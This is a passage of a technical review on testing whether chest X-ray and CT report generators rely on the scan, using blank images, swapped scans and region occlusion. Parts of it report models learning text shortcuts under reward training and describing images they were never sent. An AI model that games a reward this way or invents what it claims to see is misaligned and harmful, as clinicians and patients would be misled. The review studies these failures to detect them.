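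Training with a text-based reward can still lead a generator to use the scan. Let J_text be the highest average reward a generator can earn from the text C alone, and J_image the highest it can earn from C and the scan I together. J_image cannot be lower than J_text, because a generator that receives the scan can ignore it. When J_image is higher, the generator with the best average reward must use the scan, and training that maximises the reward will in principle find that generator. The incentive to use the scan is at most J_image − J_text. Similarly, the scan can lower the minimum training loss only by the information it adds to the text.

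A training curve shows the model's average reward, J(π), but not J_text, the reward that the best image-free generator would earn. Suppose the average reward rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The model is probably reading the scans if J_text is 0.18, but it could have reached 0.30 without them if J_text is 0.32. Finding J_text exactly would require a search over all image-free generators, but any image-free baseline gives a lower bound. One such baseline is the fixed report that was about as accurate as Liu and colleagues' reward-trained generator, though it gives only a rough bound because the test sets differed.

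### A finding that one patient in ten has

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a finding. One generator writes "absent" for every patient and agrees with the reference in 900 cases. Another reads the scans with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It finds 80 of the 100 true cases and correctly clears 810 of the other 900 patients, so it agrees with the reference in 890 cases.

F1 on positive findings reverses the order. The reader has 80 true positives, 90 false positives and 20 false negatives:

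F1 = (2 × 80) / (2 × 80 + 90 + 20) ≈ 0.59

The generator that always writes "absent" has an F1 of 0. The table adds a generator that always writes "present" and shows the average result when each generator receives another patient's scan.

| Generator | Agreement | Agreement, mismatched image | F1 | F1, mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Always "present" | 10% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
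| Reader | 89% | 76% | 0.59 | 0.13 |

A reward based on agreement would train this reader to stop reporting the finding. When the reader writes "present", it is right in only 80 of 170 cases (47%), so "absent" is more likely to be correct even after a positive reading. Liu and colleagues' label reward works this way for a single label, and reinforcement learning on it left their generator with low recall. If the reader's specificity rose to 95%, a positive reading would be right 64% of the time and the reader would agree with the reference in 93.5% of cases, so the same reward would favour using the scan. Whether an agreement reward encourages image dependence can therefore depend on how good the image encoder already is.

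F1 creates a stronger incentive, but it can't be used to identify which generator wrote a single report. For 810 of the patients, the reader and the generator that always writes "absent" produce the same correct statement and receive the same credit. The same is true of the reader and the generator that always writes "present" for 80 other patients. To tell the generators apart, an experimenter needs results from many patients, including results with mismatched images. In the columns for mismatched images, the reader's agreement falls by 13 percentage points, while the other two generators' agreement does not fall.

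### Reinforcement learning on medical questions

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning changes how much a model depends on its images. They studied question answering, so their results may not carry over to report generators. But their reward has the same gap, because it credits the model for matching the reference answer without checking the answer against the image.

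The idea came from MedVLThinker, an earlier project that trained models on medical questions. According to Zafar and colleagues, reinforcement learning on text-only questions improved results on image benchmarks by about 1.38%, while training on questions with images improved them by 0.16%. Zafar and colleagues used three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning on 23,000 text-only questions, and one trained the same way on PMC-VQA, a collection of questions about medical images.

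They drew 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and asked each one three times: with the correct image, with a blank grey image and with a mismatched one. From the answers they calculated:

- Visual Reliance Score = the image effect, with accuracy as the score
- Blank Drop = accuracy with the correct image − accuracy with the blank image
- Image Sensitivity = share of questions on which the answer with the correct image differs from the answer with the mismatched image

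The table shows each result before and after reinforcement learning on questions with images, in percent.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, correct image | Accuracy, blank image | Accuracy, mismatched image | Image Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 62 → 60 | 48 → 48 | 62 → 56 | 42 → 32 |
| PMC-VQA | 50 → 57 | 29 → 48 | 25 → 44 | 63 → 55 |
| SLAKE | 60 → 55 | 53 → 45 | 43 → 49 | 45 → 43 |
| VQA-RAD | 54 → 63 | 44 → 44 | 45 → 46 | 43 → 29 |
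| Average | 56.5 → 58.8 | 43.5 → 46.3 | 43.8 → 48.8 | 48.2 → 39.8 |

Average accuracy rose by 2.3 points, while the share of answers that changed with the image fell by 8.4 points. The fall is the more reliable result because it amounts to 34 answers out of 400 and occurred on all four benchmarks. The rise in accuracy amounts to nine questions, and accuracy fell on two of the benchmarks.

PMC-VQA gives the clearest evidence that the model learned to answer from the text. Accuracy rose by 7 points with the correct image, but by 19 points with a blank or mismatched one. The model had trained on PMC-VQA questions, so this is where it could most easily have learned which answers tend to be right regardless of the image.

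On VQA-RAD, the trained model's accuracy rose 9 points with the correct image and barely changed with a blank or mismatched one, which suggests that its improvement depended on having the right image. Zafar and colleagues nevertheless describe a collapse of image sensitivity on this benchmark. Some of the changes in the original model's answers when the image was replaced may have been arbitrary, and training could have removed those while keeping the useful ones.

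The averages support part of that explanation. Zafar and colleagues also report how often an answer was right only with the correct image (26.8% before training, 23.2% after) and how often it was right only with the mismatched one (14.0% before, 13.3% after). The remaining changes, from one wrong answer to another, fell from about 7.4% to 3.3%, which accounts for roughly half of the drop in Image Sensitivity. Most of the other half comes from the decline in answers that were right only with the correct image.

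An answer that stays the same when the image changes may still depend on the image, because the correct answer may be the same for both images. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that 60.2% of the trained model's answers don't depend on the image at all.

The version trained without images averaged 56.2% accuracy, about the same as the original, and its Image Sensitivity was slightly higher, at 50.0%. On PathVQA it did better with mismatched images (65%) than with correct ones (56%). Zafar and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model uses text shortcuts, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −21 to +5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

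Zafar and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for statements that use the language of observation, such as "shows" or "irregular", and add something not in the question. Their Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate is the share of questions on which the model makes such a statement and gives the same answer for both images. The rate was 38% for the original model and 43% after training with images. It includes cases where the same answer is correct for both images, so the increase is more informative than the level.

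In one example, the researchers replaced an abdominal CT with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. The text-trained model noted that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, then described a liver of normal size and shape. The image-trained model declined to give a definite answer. In this case, at least, the image-trained model responded better to the change, despite its lower average sensitivity.

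### High scores from a handful of reports

Text scores can also hide how little the reports vary between patients. Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on chest X-rays and generated reports for 2,000 studies. With the same model, they compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, with sampling, which draws words at random according to their probabilities.

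| | BERTScore F1 | ROUGE-L | Distinct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.3% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 97.05% |
| Radiologists' reports | – | – | 82.45% |

With greedy decoding, the model produced about six different reports for 2,000 patients. Words such as "mastectomy" were strongly associated with female patients in the radiologists' reports, but lost that association in the model's. A team that picked its decoding method by these scores would still choose greedy decoding. In another model, LLaVA-Rad, greedy decoding reduced the share of distinct reports from 91.05% to 45.7%, but the text-similarity scores differed by at most 2%.

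The number of different reports a generator produces does not show whether it uses the scan. A generator with only six reports could still choose among them according to the image. If all its reports are different, the variety may come from random sampling, and Parikh and colleagues found signs of unsupported variety. "Pneumothorax" was about equally common in radiologists' reports on men and women, but sampling at a low temperature made the word strongly associated with men in the generated reports. They did not test the effect of blanking or swapping images.

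In an experiment by Wang (2023), *Reading Radiology Imaging Like The Radiologist*, wording scores and clinical scores moved in opposite directions. The generator retrieves the reports of three training images with similar patterns of disease and keeps their abnormal sentences. To choose the next word, the decoder averages the probability of generating it in the usual way and the probability of copying it from those sentences.

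Without the copying mechanism, BLEU-3 on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.151 to 0.165 and ROUGE-L from 0.281 to 0.293, while CheXbert F1 fell from 0.315 to 0.275. Wang suggests that the generator went back to describing normal anatomy, which easily increases overlap because it makes up most of a typical report. The scores fit this explanation, although counting normal sentences would test it more directly. A reward based on BLEU or ROUGE would have favoured the version without copying, even though it was worse at reporting disease.

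### Public leaderboards

ReXrank, a public leaderboard for chest X-ray report generators, ranks systems by the same kinds of comparison that are used as rewards. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists eight metrics, all of which compare the generated report with a reference report without using the scan. Five of them are BLEU-2, BERTScore, RadGraph F1, GREEN and RadCliQ-v1 (the default for ranking). The other three are SembScore, which compares CheXbert labels; RaTEScore, which compares medical entities while allowing for synonyms and negation; and FineRadScore, which uses a language model to list the corrections that would turn the generated report into the reference.

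The leaderboard's first challenge, which ran from December 2024 to March 2025, kept the same eight metrics but ranked results by FineRadScore. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 systems on 10,000 private studies from 67 US sites. The order changed with the metric, and MoERad-IU had the best RadCliQ result but came sixth on FineRadScore. It owed its position largely to normal studies and came 13th on abnormal ones.

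Other systems also did much better on normal studies, where a language prior alone is most likely to be right. MAIRA-2 wrote reports without significant errors for 91.95% of normal studies and 41.98% of abnormal ones. The gap does not prove that MAIRA-2 relies on its prior, because abnormal scans are also harder to read and present more chances for error.

Some teams now train on the metrics that leaderboards use. *Scaling medical imaging report generation* (2026) introduces UniRG, which applies reinforcement learning directly to evaluation metrics because, according to the paper, ordinary fine-tuning tends to overfit to boilerplate. Microsoft's *UniRG* announcement describes a reward that combines rule-based scores, semantic scores and a language model's judgement of clinical errors, and reports first place on ReXrank as of 22 January 2026. That ranking shows that UniRG's reports agree with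 the references better than those of earlier systems. Because the training and the ranking use related measures, it is weaker evidence that UniRG reads scans better.

For systems that receive only the scan, leaderboard organisers could use Babar and colleagues' permutation test to measure how much scores depend on the image, with little computation. ReXrank also provides the patient's age, sex and reason for referral, and systems such as MAIRA-2 use some of this text, so its organisers would have to run those systems again with mismatched images.

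## 2024 to 2026: What happens to reports when the whole image is removed or exchanged

A text-based score cannot show whether a generator used the scan, but an experimenter can test this by removing the scan or swapping it for another patient's and seeing what changes. A less direct method keeps the scan and checks whether the model's output varies with what the scan shows. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this less direct method in *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet* to test GPT-4o and GPT-4-vision-preview, two general-purpose OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

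### Reading the scan and writing the report

Jiang and colleagues took 800 chest X-ray studies from three collections and split report generation into two tasks. In the first, the model listed the conditions shown in the scan. In the second, it wrote the report from a list of the conditions that the radiologist had found or ruled out.

GPT-4o was much better at writing impressions from known conditions than at identifying conditions in a scan. When it wrote impressions from the scan, its F1 on positive CheXbert labels, averaged over labels, was 0.123. With the true conditions in the prompt, its F1 was 0.879. When it listed the conditions from the scan, its F1 on MIMIC-CXR was only 0.161. Two radiologists judged the impressions that GPT-4-vision-preview wrote from the true conditions to be clinically usable in 36 of 50 cases, compared with 46 for a fine-tuned Llama-2 model and 50 for the original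 reports.

Text in the prompt could make up for some of this. On MIMIC-CXR, adding the reason for the referral raised the F1 of GPT-4o's findings from 0.134 to 0.273. Adding sample reports, step-by-step reasoning or descriptions of the conditions gave scores between 0.155 and 0.172. The reason for the referral may have helped GPT-4o interpret the scan, or it may have suggested which disease to mention regardless of what the scan showed. Adding it made little difference on IU X-Ray.

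Jiang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's labels depended on the scan. They sorted 300 MIMIC-CXR studies into 13 groups, one for each condition in the radiologists' reports, and used a chi-squared test to compare how often GPT-4o reported each condition in each group. A model that can read scans should report edema (fluid in the lungs) more often in the edema group than in the others. The chi-squared statistic was 66 for GPT-4o's labels (144 degrees of freedom, p = 1.00) and 1,770 for the radiologists' labels. Jiang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o labels conditions independently of what the scan shows.

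This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. If the groups had the same distribution and the test's assumptions held, the statistic would average 144, with a standard deviation of about 17. A value of 66 is so far below 144 that the assumptions almost certainly failed. One likely reason is that a patient with several conditions belongs to several groups, which makes the groups look alike. Another is that when a model gives nearly every patient the same labels, those labels vary less than the test assumes. The radiologists' labels can't serve as a comparison because they differ between groups by design. For example, every study in the edema group has edema.

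Jiang and colleagues' second test suggests that GPT-4o's labels did depend on the scan, though weakly. For three of the groups, they checked whether GPT-4o reported each of four other common conditions at an unusual rate. They found a clear difference in 5 of the 12 cases, where chance alone would produce fewer than one. The 12 cases did not include the most direct comparison, such as whether GPT-4o reports edema more often in patients who have it. The study shows convincingly that GPT-4o read chest X-rays badly, but the team would have had to change the scans to measure how much its text depended on them.

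### A CT generator with the wrong scan

Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression*, did change the input to their generator. Their system, Ker-VLJEPA-3B, writes reports on chest CT scans of up to 600 slices. It compresses the slices into 32 image tokens, one for each horizontal band of the chest, and passes them to a three-billion-parameter Llama decoder. In the third of four training phases, the decoder learns from text that describes only the abnormalities in each scan. In the fourth, it learns from radiologists' full reports.

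The team generated reports for 304 scans under four conditions: with the correct image tokens, with every token set to zero, with the tokens replaced by random numbers, and with another patient's tokens. A text classifier then checked each report for 18 abnormalities. The table gives F1 and precision, both averaged over the 18 abnormalities.

| Image tokens | F1 after phase 3 | F1 after phase 4 | Precision after phase 3 | Precision after phase 4 |
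|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scan | 0.222 | 0.190 | 0.408 | 0.298 |
| Another patient's scan | 0.122 | 0.119 | 0.204 | 0.137 |
| Random numbers | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.156 | 0.129 |
| All zeros | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.114 | 0.146 |

The correct scan accounts for about half the score, so this generator depends on its images far more than the systems of 2021 seemed to. However, it still achieves about half the score without the correct scan.

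Bumgardner and colleagues emphasise the first reading and state that 56.6% of generation quality comes from patient-specific visual content. That figure is how far F1 fell when they zeroed the tokens after phase 3. Zeroing also removes what all chest CTs have in common, so substituting a mismatched scan is a better test of patient-specific content. With mismatched scans, F1 fell by 45% after phase 3 and by 37% after phase 4.

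The surviving half of the score does not measure the language prior's contribution, because a generator that relied entirely on the scan would also keep part of its score. If a perfect reader accurately reported the scan of another patient chosen at random, its precision and recall for each abnormality would both equal the share of patients who have that abnormality, and so would its F1. Based on the number of cases of each abnormality among the 2,984 scans in the full validation set, its average F1 would be about 0.19, which is higher than the 0.12 that Ker-VLJEPA-3B kept.

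A generator can also score well without using the scan. By the same counts, listing all 18 abnormalities for every patient would give an F1 of about 0.31, higher than Ker-VLJEPA-3B achieved with the correct scans. Both calculations, which assume that the 304 scans resemble the full set, show why a percentage of F1 is hard to interpret. The image effect, 0.100 after phase 3 and 0.071 after phase 4, is a more defensible measure of how much the correct scan adds.

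It is less clear how far these figures apply to the system's best-known results. On the full validation set, Ker-VLJEPA-3B had an F1 of 0.422 after phase 3 and 0.429 after phase 4, about twice its scores with the correct scans in this test. A smaller sample would not normally halve an average F1, so the test runs probably differed in some other way. The small sample does make the scores noisy, because some findings are rare. About 7% of patients in the full set have fluid around the heart, which would be only about 22 of the 304 in the sample.

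### Why the loss hardly rose

Bumgardner and colleagues also measured the usual training loss on 200 scans, with teacher forcing. After phase 3, the loss was 1.200 per token with the correct scan, 1.211 with zeroed tokens and 1.264 with another patient's scan. Zeroing the tokens had more than halved F1, but it raised the loss by only 0.9%. Using another patient's scan raised it by 5.3%. After phase 4, the corresponding increases were 1.1% and 5.3%.

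A small rise in loss can accompany a large fall in F1 because the loss averages over every token, while F1 depends on a few. Suppose a 300-token report contains five words that decide which findings it mentions, and the model gives the correct word a probability of 60% with the scan and 30% without it. Removing the scan raises the loss on each of these words by ln 2, or 0.69. Averaged over 300 tokens, the rise is 0.012, or about 1% of a loss of 1.2. But a generator that samples words from these probabilities will write the correct finding half as often.

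About 90% of the tokens in the radiologists' reports describe normal anatomy, which fits this explanation, but averaging cannot explain everything. Bumgardner and colleagues report that removing the image raised the loss by 0.020 on disease-specific words and 0.011 on general text, and they describe the effect on disease-specific words as twice as strong. That effect is still very small, equivalent to a fall of about 2% in the probability of a disease word.

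Teacher forcing can explain why even the disease words hardly changed. When the model predicts "effusion", it may already have been given the radiologist's words "small left pleural", and few other words could come next. The scan matters most when a report starts describing a finding, and most disease words come after that point.

According to a published summary of *Rethinking Radiology Report Generation*, Cheng and Subramanian varied how much of the true report they gave LLaVA-Rad, a chest X-ray report generator. The model then wrote the remaining sentences, once with the real X-ray and once with a black image. The fewer sentences it had left to write, the less the real X-ray improved the score.

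This design changed both the length of the preceding text and the sentences being scored. The score covers most of the report when K is large, but only the last sentence when K is 1. Chest X-ray reports often end with a routine remark about the bones, as a reference report in Yang and colleagues' paper does. If the last sentences are more predictable than the earlier ones, the gap would narrow even if the model relied on the image just as much throughout. A cleaner test would score the same sentence every time and vary only how much of the true report comes before it.

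In the CT results, mismatched scans raised the loss much more than zeroed tokens did, yet F1 was slightly higher with the mismatched scans. Bumgardner and colleagues call zeroed tokens a "known unknown" that leads the model to write cautiously, whereas a wrong scan misleads it. But the reports written with zeroed tokens were not cautious. Precision after phase 3 fell from 0.408 to 0.114, and the team itself says that the model reports findings indiscriminately in this condition.

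A model's probabilities can be cautious even when its reports are not. Suppose 20% of patients have a finding, but this patient does not. A model with no information about the patient might give "present" a probability of 20%, for a loss of 0.22. A model given someone else's scan that shows the finding might give "present" 90%, for a loss of 2.3. The loss therefore penalises a confident error far more than an uninformed estimate. F1 depends only on which findings the model writes down, so a wrong guess counts the same however confident the model was.

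The 5.3% rise is better evidence of image dependence than its size suggests, because the mismatched tokens came from real scans. They were not an unusual kind of input for the model, so they could raise the loss only if their content affected its predictions.

### Reports on pictures that show nothing

Yang and colleagues gave an all-black image to seven chest X-ray report generators, including their own, RadCarve. They used CheXbert to count how many of 12 conditions each report mentioned, then compared each system's result on the black image with its average over 500 real X-rays.

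| System | Sentences, real → black | Conditions mentioned, real → black | Conditions reported as present or uncertain, real → black |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEX | 6.7 → 6 | 4.6 → 3 | 2.9 → 1 |
| RGRG | 7.8 → 3 | 5.1 → 3 | 1.5 → 0 |
| MAIRA-2 | 5.5 → 6 | 2.8 → 2 | 0.9 → 0 |
| CURE | 41.4 → 36 | 8.1 → 7 | 4.3 → 3 |
| PriorRG | 3.7 → 3 | 3.5 → 2 | 2.2 → 1 |
| R2Gen-Mamba | 4.6 → 4 | 3.6 → 4 | 0.6 → 1 |
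| RadCarve | 7.0 → 1 | 4.9 → 0 | 1.6 → 0 |

Six of the seven systems mentioned at least two conditions when given a blank image, and four of them reported at least one as present or uncertain. ChEX wrote "The heart is mildly enlarged", and CURE reported a new opacity. RGRG mentioned three conditions but reported none as present.

RadCarve generated a single sentence, which compared the picture with an earlier study and reported "little overall change in the appearance of the heart and lungs". There was no earlier study, and the picture showed no heart or lungs. CheXbert detected none of the 12 conditions in it, but the sentence is no better supported than the others, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

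RadCarve wrote so little because the component that decides which parts of the chest to describe selected only the left lung in the black picture, compared with an average of 5.6 groups of regions on real X-rays. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues bypassed this component and told the system which regions to describe. RadCarve's text generator then produced text for 52% of the requests with a black picture, close to RGRG's 56%.

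General-purpose models will describe an X-ray they were never sent. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls a description of a missing image a "mirage" if it expresses no doubt. The researchers wrote questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, and sent them to models without the images. Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that are common in evaluations, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

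Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, including a chest X-ray, without supplying the images, and repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, as were refusals and statements that there was no image, but diagnoses of disease outnumbered them overall. A language prior therefore does not always favour a normal report. A model trained on radiology reports learns that most findings are absent, while a general-purpose model may have learned that people who ask for a diagnosis usually have something wrong with them.

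The wording of the prompt also affected these results. On question answering, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy when images were missing and the prompt did not mention it. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. "No image" can therefore mean at least two conditions, and a paper that uses one should state what the prompt told the model.

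High accuracy without images may reflect the questions more than the model. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with three billion parameters on the text of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray question set. On the test questions, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The trained model is a much stronger image-free baseline than a fixed answer because it can learn clues from the questions. The same approach would work for report generation, though these results cover only question answering.

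Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without images. They argue that if the distribution of answers does not change, the model is by definition not basing its reasoning on the images. But the distribution can stay the same even when the model depends completely on the images. Suppose 20% of patients have an effusion. With the scans, a model reports an effusion in exactly those patients, and without them it reports one in a random 20%. The overall share is the same, although every correct answer in the first case came from a scan. Detecting this dependence requires comparing the answers for each patient.

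### What else a blank image changes

When a blank image changes the output, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the missing evidence. RGRG, for example, detects regions of the chest and then describes them. In the black image it detected 10 regions, compared with an average of 24.6, so its report became shorter at least partly because the detector found less anatomy. The result does not show whether RGRG's sentences about disease depend on evidence of disease.

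Zeroed image tokens raise the same difficulty. Bumgardner and colleagues explain that their decoder performs worse when the norm (vector length) of image tokens is very different from that of its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They therefore rescale the image tokens to an average norm of about 1.15. A zeroed token has a norm of 0, which creates the mismatch the rescaling is meant to prevent.

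The results put a rough limit on how much the unfamiliar form of the zeroed tokens mattered. After phase 3, F1 fell by 0.126 with zeroed tokens and by 0.100 with another patient's tokens, which were familiar in form. Most of the fall therefore occurred even when the input was familiar. The remaining 0.026 could come from the unfamiliar form, from losing what all chest scans have in common, or from chance, since the system samples its words at random. After phase 4, the difference between the two falls was 0.015.

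No such limit is available for generators that have been tested only with blank images. An unfamiliar image could also hide a generator's dependence on the scan. The generator might respond to any unfamiliar image by writing a standard normal report, which for a healthy patient would be the same as the report it wrote after reading the real scan.

### How often a swap should change the report

A mismatched scan avoids this problem, but the two patients may have the same findings. Cohere Labs' post *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes a question-answering experiment on the same benchmarks that Zafar and colleagues used. It treats stable performance across real, blank and mismatched images as a sign that a model relies on text. For a random swap, stable performance is such a sign only if the correct output would usually have changed.

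In a collection where 70% of studies are normal, it often would not:

| Original patient | Scan from | Share of random pairs | Should the findings in the report change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal patient | 49% | No |
| Normal | Abnormal patient | 21% | Yes |
| Abnormal | Normal patient | 21% | Yes |
| Abnormal | Abnormal patient | 9% | Only if the abnormalities differ |

A perfect reader would report different findings for at most 51% of the pairs. If an experimenter swaps the scans at random and the findings change in 40% of the reports, that rate is already more than three-quarters of the maximum. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the generator ignores the scan 60% of the time.

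How often a random swap pairs patients with similar findings depends on the collection. Only about 35–40% of the scans in Bumgardner and colleagues' data are normal, so a random swap pairs two normal patients in about 12–16% of cases. But two abnormal patients can still share a common finding such as a lung nodule, which 45% of the patients in their validation set have.

For a single finding, it is possible to calculate how much a random swap understates the dependence. Let p be the share of patients who have the finding, s the share of those patients for whom the generator reports it, and f the share of the other patients for whom the generator reports it anyway. The effect of interest is

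d = s − f

which is 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for a generator that ignores the scan. The earlier formula for the permutation test gives the average fall in agreement with the reference after a random swap. In terms of s and f, it becomes

fall in agreement = 2p(1 − p) × d

The factor 2p(1 − p) is the probability that exactly one of two randomly chosen patients has the finding. The other pairs add nothing to the total fall, but they still count in the denominator of the average.

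In the earlier example, where one patient in ten has the finding, one reader had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its d is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, but a random swap lowered its agreement by only 13 percentage points because only 18% of random pairs differ on the finding. If the experimenter instead takes only patients with the finding and replaces their scans with scans from patients without it, the share of reports that mention the finding falls from 80% to 10%. The measured effects are 13 and 70 points, even though the generator and its dependence on the scan are the same in both tests.

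### Designing a fairer swap

The calculation shows that the partner should have different findings, but it should otherwise resemble the original patient. If the original is an elderly man lying in intensive care and the partner is a young woman standing in a clinic, the report may change because of the equipment, age or position. Matching on sex, age, view and medical devices makes these explanations less likely. The partners' findings usually come from labels extracted from reports, so some pairs labelled as different will actually be alike, which makes the effect look smaller.

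A partner chosen this way gives a narrower measurement than a random one. It shows how strongly the generator responds when the findings differ, but not how much an average patient's report depends on the scan. To cover both, a team can report d together with the share of patients who have the finding.

Text that accompanied the original image can conflict with its replacement. If the referral mentions a known effusion and the new scan shows none, the swap also tests whether the generator follows the text or the image. The experimenter could leave out text that names the finding, or analyse those cases separately.

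The statistical analysis should compare each patient's report from the correct scan with the same patient's report from the swapped one. Suppose a generator mentions an effusion for 60 of 100 patients with the correct scans and for 50 with the swapped ones, with 12 reports losing the effusion after the swap and 2 gaining it. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the 14 changed reports would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Treating the results as two unrelated groups of 100 ignores the pairing and gives a difference of 10 points with a standard error of about 7, which could easily be chance. The opposite mistake is to give one unusual scan to many different patients and count the results as independent.

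No single swap can rule out every other explanation, so an experimenter needs to compare several conditions on the same patients while keeping the text and generation settings fixed.

| Comparison | What a difference can reveal |
|---|---|
| Correct scan and the same scan run again | Random variation in the generator's wording or findings |
| Correct scan and a partner with the same findings | A response to features other than the findings, such as body shape or equipment |
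| Correct scan and a partner with different findings | A response to the findings, plus the two effects above |
| Mismatched scan and blank image | The effect of an unfamiliar input, together with whatever all scans have in common |
| Missing image with and without a warning in the prompt | How far the result depends on what the model has been told |

The repeat run matters most for generators that sample their words. Parikh and colleagues' model wrote a different report for almost every patient when it sampled, so a change in wording after a swap would mean little. Counting changes in the findings helps, but findings can also vary from run to run. If 10% of them change when the scan stays the same and 40% change after a swap, only the additional 30 percentage points are evidence that the scan mattered.

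Even a well-matched swap replaces everything in the scan. If the original shows a pneumothorax and a drain and the replacement shows neither, a generator that detects only the drain would stop reporting the pneumothorax, and so would one that detects the collapsed lung. Using a replacement that also has a drain would distinguish the two generators, but the experimenter would have to suspect the drain already.

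## June to October 2026: Tests that hide only the evidence for one finding

Region occlusion can show whether a generator wrote "pleural effusion" because it detected the fluid or because it detected an enlarged heart, which often accompanies an effusion. The experimenter covers only the fluid, leaves the heart visible, and runs the generator again. Swapping the whole scan cannot distinguish the two cases.

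To hide only the evidence for one finding, an experimenter has to know where that evidence is on the image. Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, built a benchmark from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, two collections that already had boxes marking findings on the images. They gave every box a CheXpert label, which links the marked area to one of the standard findings. An experimenter can then cover the areas marked for one disease and check whether the new report still mentions it.

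### Direct and contextual shortcuts

SHOVIR compares a model's output on clean images with its output when specific regions are covered, at both the image level and the disease level. The comparison separates two failures. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding after the visual evidence for it is covered. In a contextual shortcut, the model detects a finding less often when other diseases in the same scan are covered, even though the finding itself is still visible.

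For a single patient, let rₖ(I) be 1 if the report on image I states finding k, and 0 if it does not. Write I₋ₖ for the image with the evidence for k covered, and I₋ₘ for the image with another disease, m, covered instead. Then:

- direct shortcut: rₖ(I) = 1 and rₖ(I₋ₖ) = 1
- contextual shortcut: rₖ(I) = 1 and rₖ(I₋ₘ) = 0

One statement can meet both conditions. A generator that infers an effusion from an enlarged heart will keep reporting the effusion when the fluid is covered, but will stop when the heart is covered.

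Ruffini and colleagues tested eight vision-language models and found that shortcut behaviour varied substantially between architectures and between the two datasets, so a model's result on one dataset may not describe how it behaves on another. The models that wrote the best reports on clean images did not necessarily rank highest on spatial grounding. This is a good reason not to substitute a report-quality ranking for a grounding test, but it doesn't show that the two rankings are unrelated. The finding would hold even if only a few models changed places between them.

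### One covered effusion

In a hypothetical case, a patient has fluid around the right lung and an enlarged heart, and the generator reports both. The experimenter then runs the generator on several altered versions of the scan, with these results.

| Scan | Does the report mention a right pleural effusion? |
|---|---|
| Original | Yes |
| Fluid at the base of the right lung covered | Yes |
| Same-sized patch over healthy lung | Yes |
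| Heart covered | No |
| Another patient, no effusion, same patch at the base of the right lung | No |

If the report still mentions an effusion when the fluid is covered, the model may be relying on a direct shortcut, or it may be detecting signs of the fluid outside the box. A radiologist should therefore read the covered scan too, to check whether any sign of an effusion remains.

The patch might also look like disease. Fluid is pale on a chest X-ray and air is dark, so a pale rectangle at the base of the lung can resemble an effusion, and a black one can resemble air where there should be lung. In the last row, the same patch in the same place does not lead the generator to report an effusion in a patient without one, so the patch probably did not create the finding in the first patient either.

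Covering the heart removes the effusion from the report, while covering healthy lung does not, so the generator's statement about the effusion depended on the heart. A more careful test would include many patients and use a control patch as large as the heart, since a bigger patch disturbs the image more.

The verdict does not show how the heart influenced the statement. The image encoder may have associated a large heart with fluid. Or the decoder may give "effusion" a lower probability because, with the heart covered, the report no longer includes "the heart is enlarged". To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could keep the heart covered, start the report with that sentence, and let the generator continue. If the report then mentions an effusion again, the sentence was enough to produce the statement.

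Some dependence on context is reasonable. A radiologist who sees a faint haze in both lungs is more likely to call it edema if the heart is large, and may be less sure if the heart is hidden. The same behavior is acceptable in a generator when the haze is ambiguous, but leaving out a large, plainly visible effusion because the heart is hidden is much harder to defend.

### An audit with control patches

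In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) combined region occlusion with a control patch and an image swap. They used yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray shows a given finding, and they note that models may use the image differently when generating reports.

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, put 2,575 questions to nine systems. The team asked each question with the original image and then changed the image in up to three ways, each with its own measure:

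- They covered the region that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. The causal grounding rate (CGR) is the share of correct answers that change.
- They covered a region of the same size elsewhere. Irrelevant-mask stability (IS) is the share of answers that stay the same.
- They substituted another patient's X-ray with the same label for the finding in question. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of correct answers that stay the same.

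CGR alone can mislead, because a model may change its answer in response to any black rectangle. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of the control patch:

grounding-specificity premium = CGR − (100 − IS)

The results are in percent.

| System | Accuracy | CGR | IS | UAR | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.2 | 33.2 | 96.0 | 80.4 | Uses image |
| GPT-5 | 64.7 | 24.5 | 90.3 | 75.4 | Uses image |
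| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.9 | 17.5 | 90.1 | 78.7 | Uses image |
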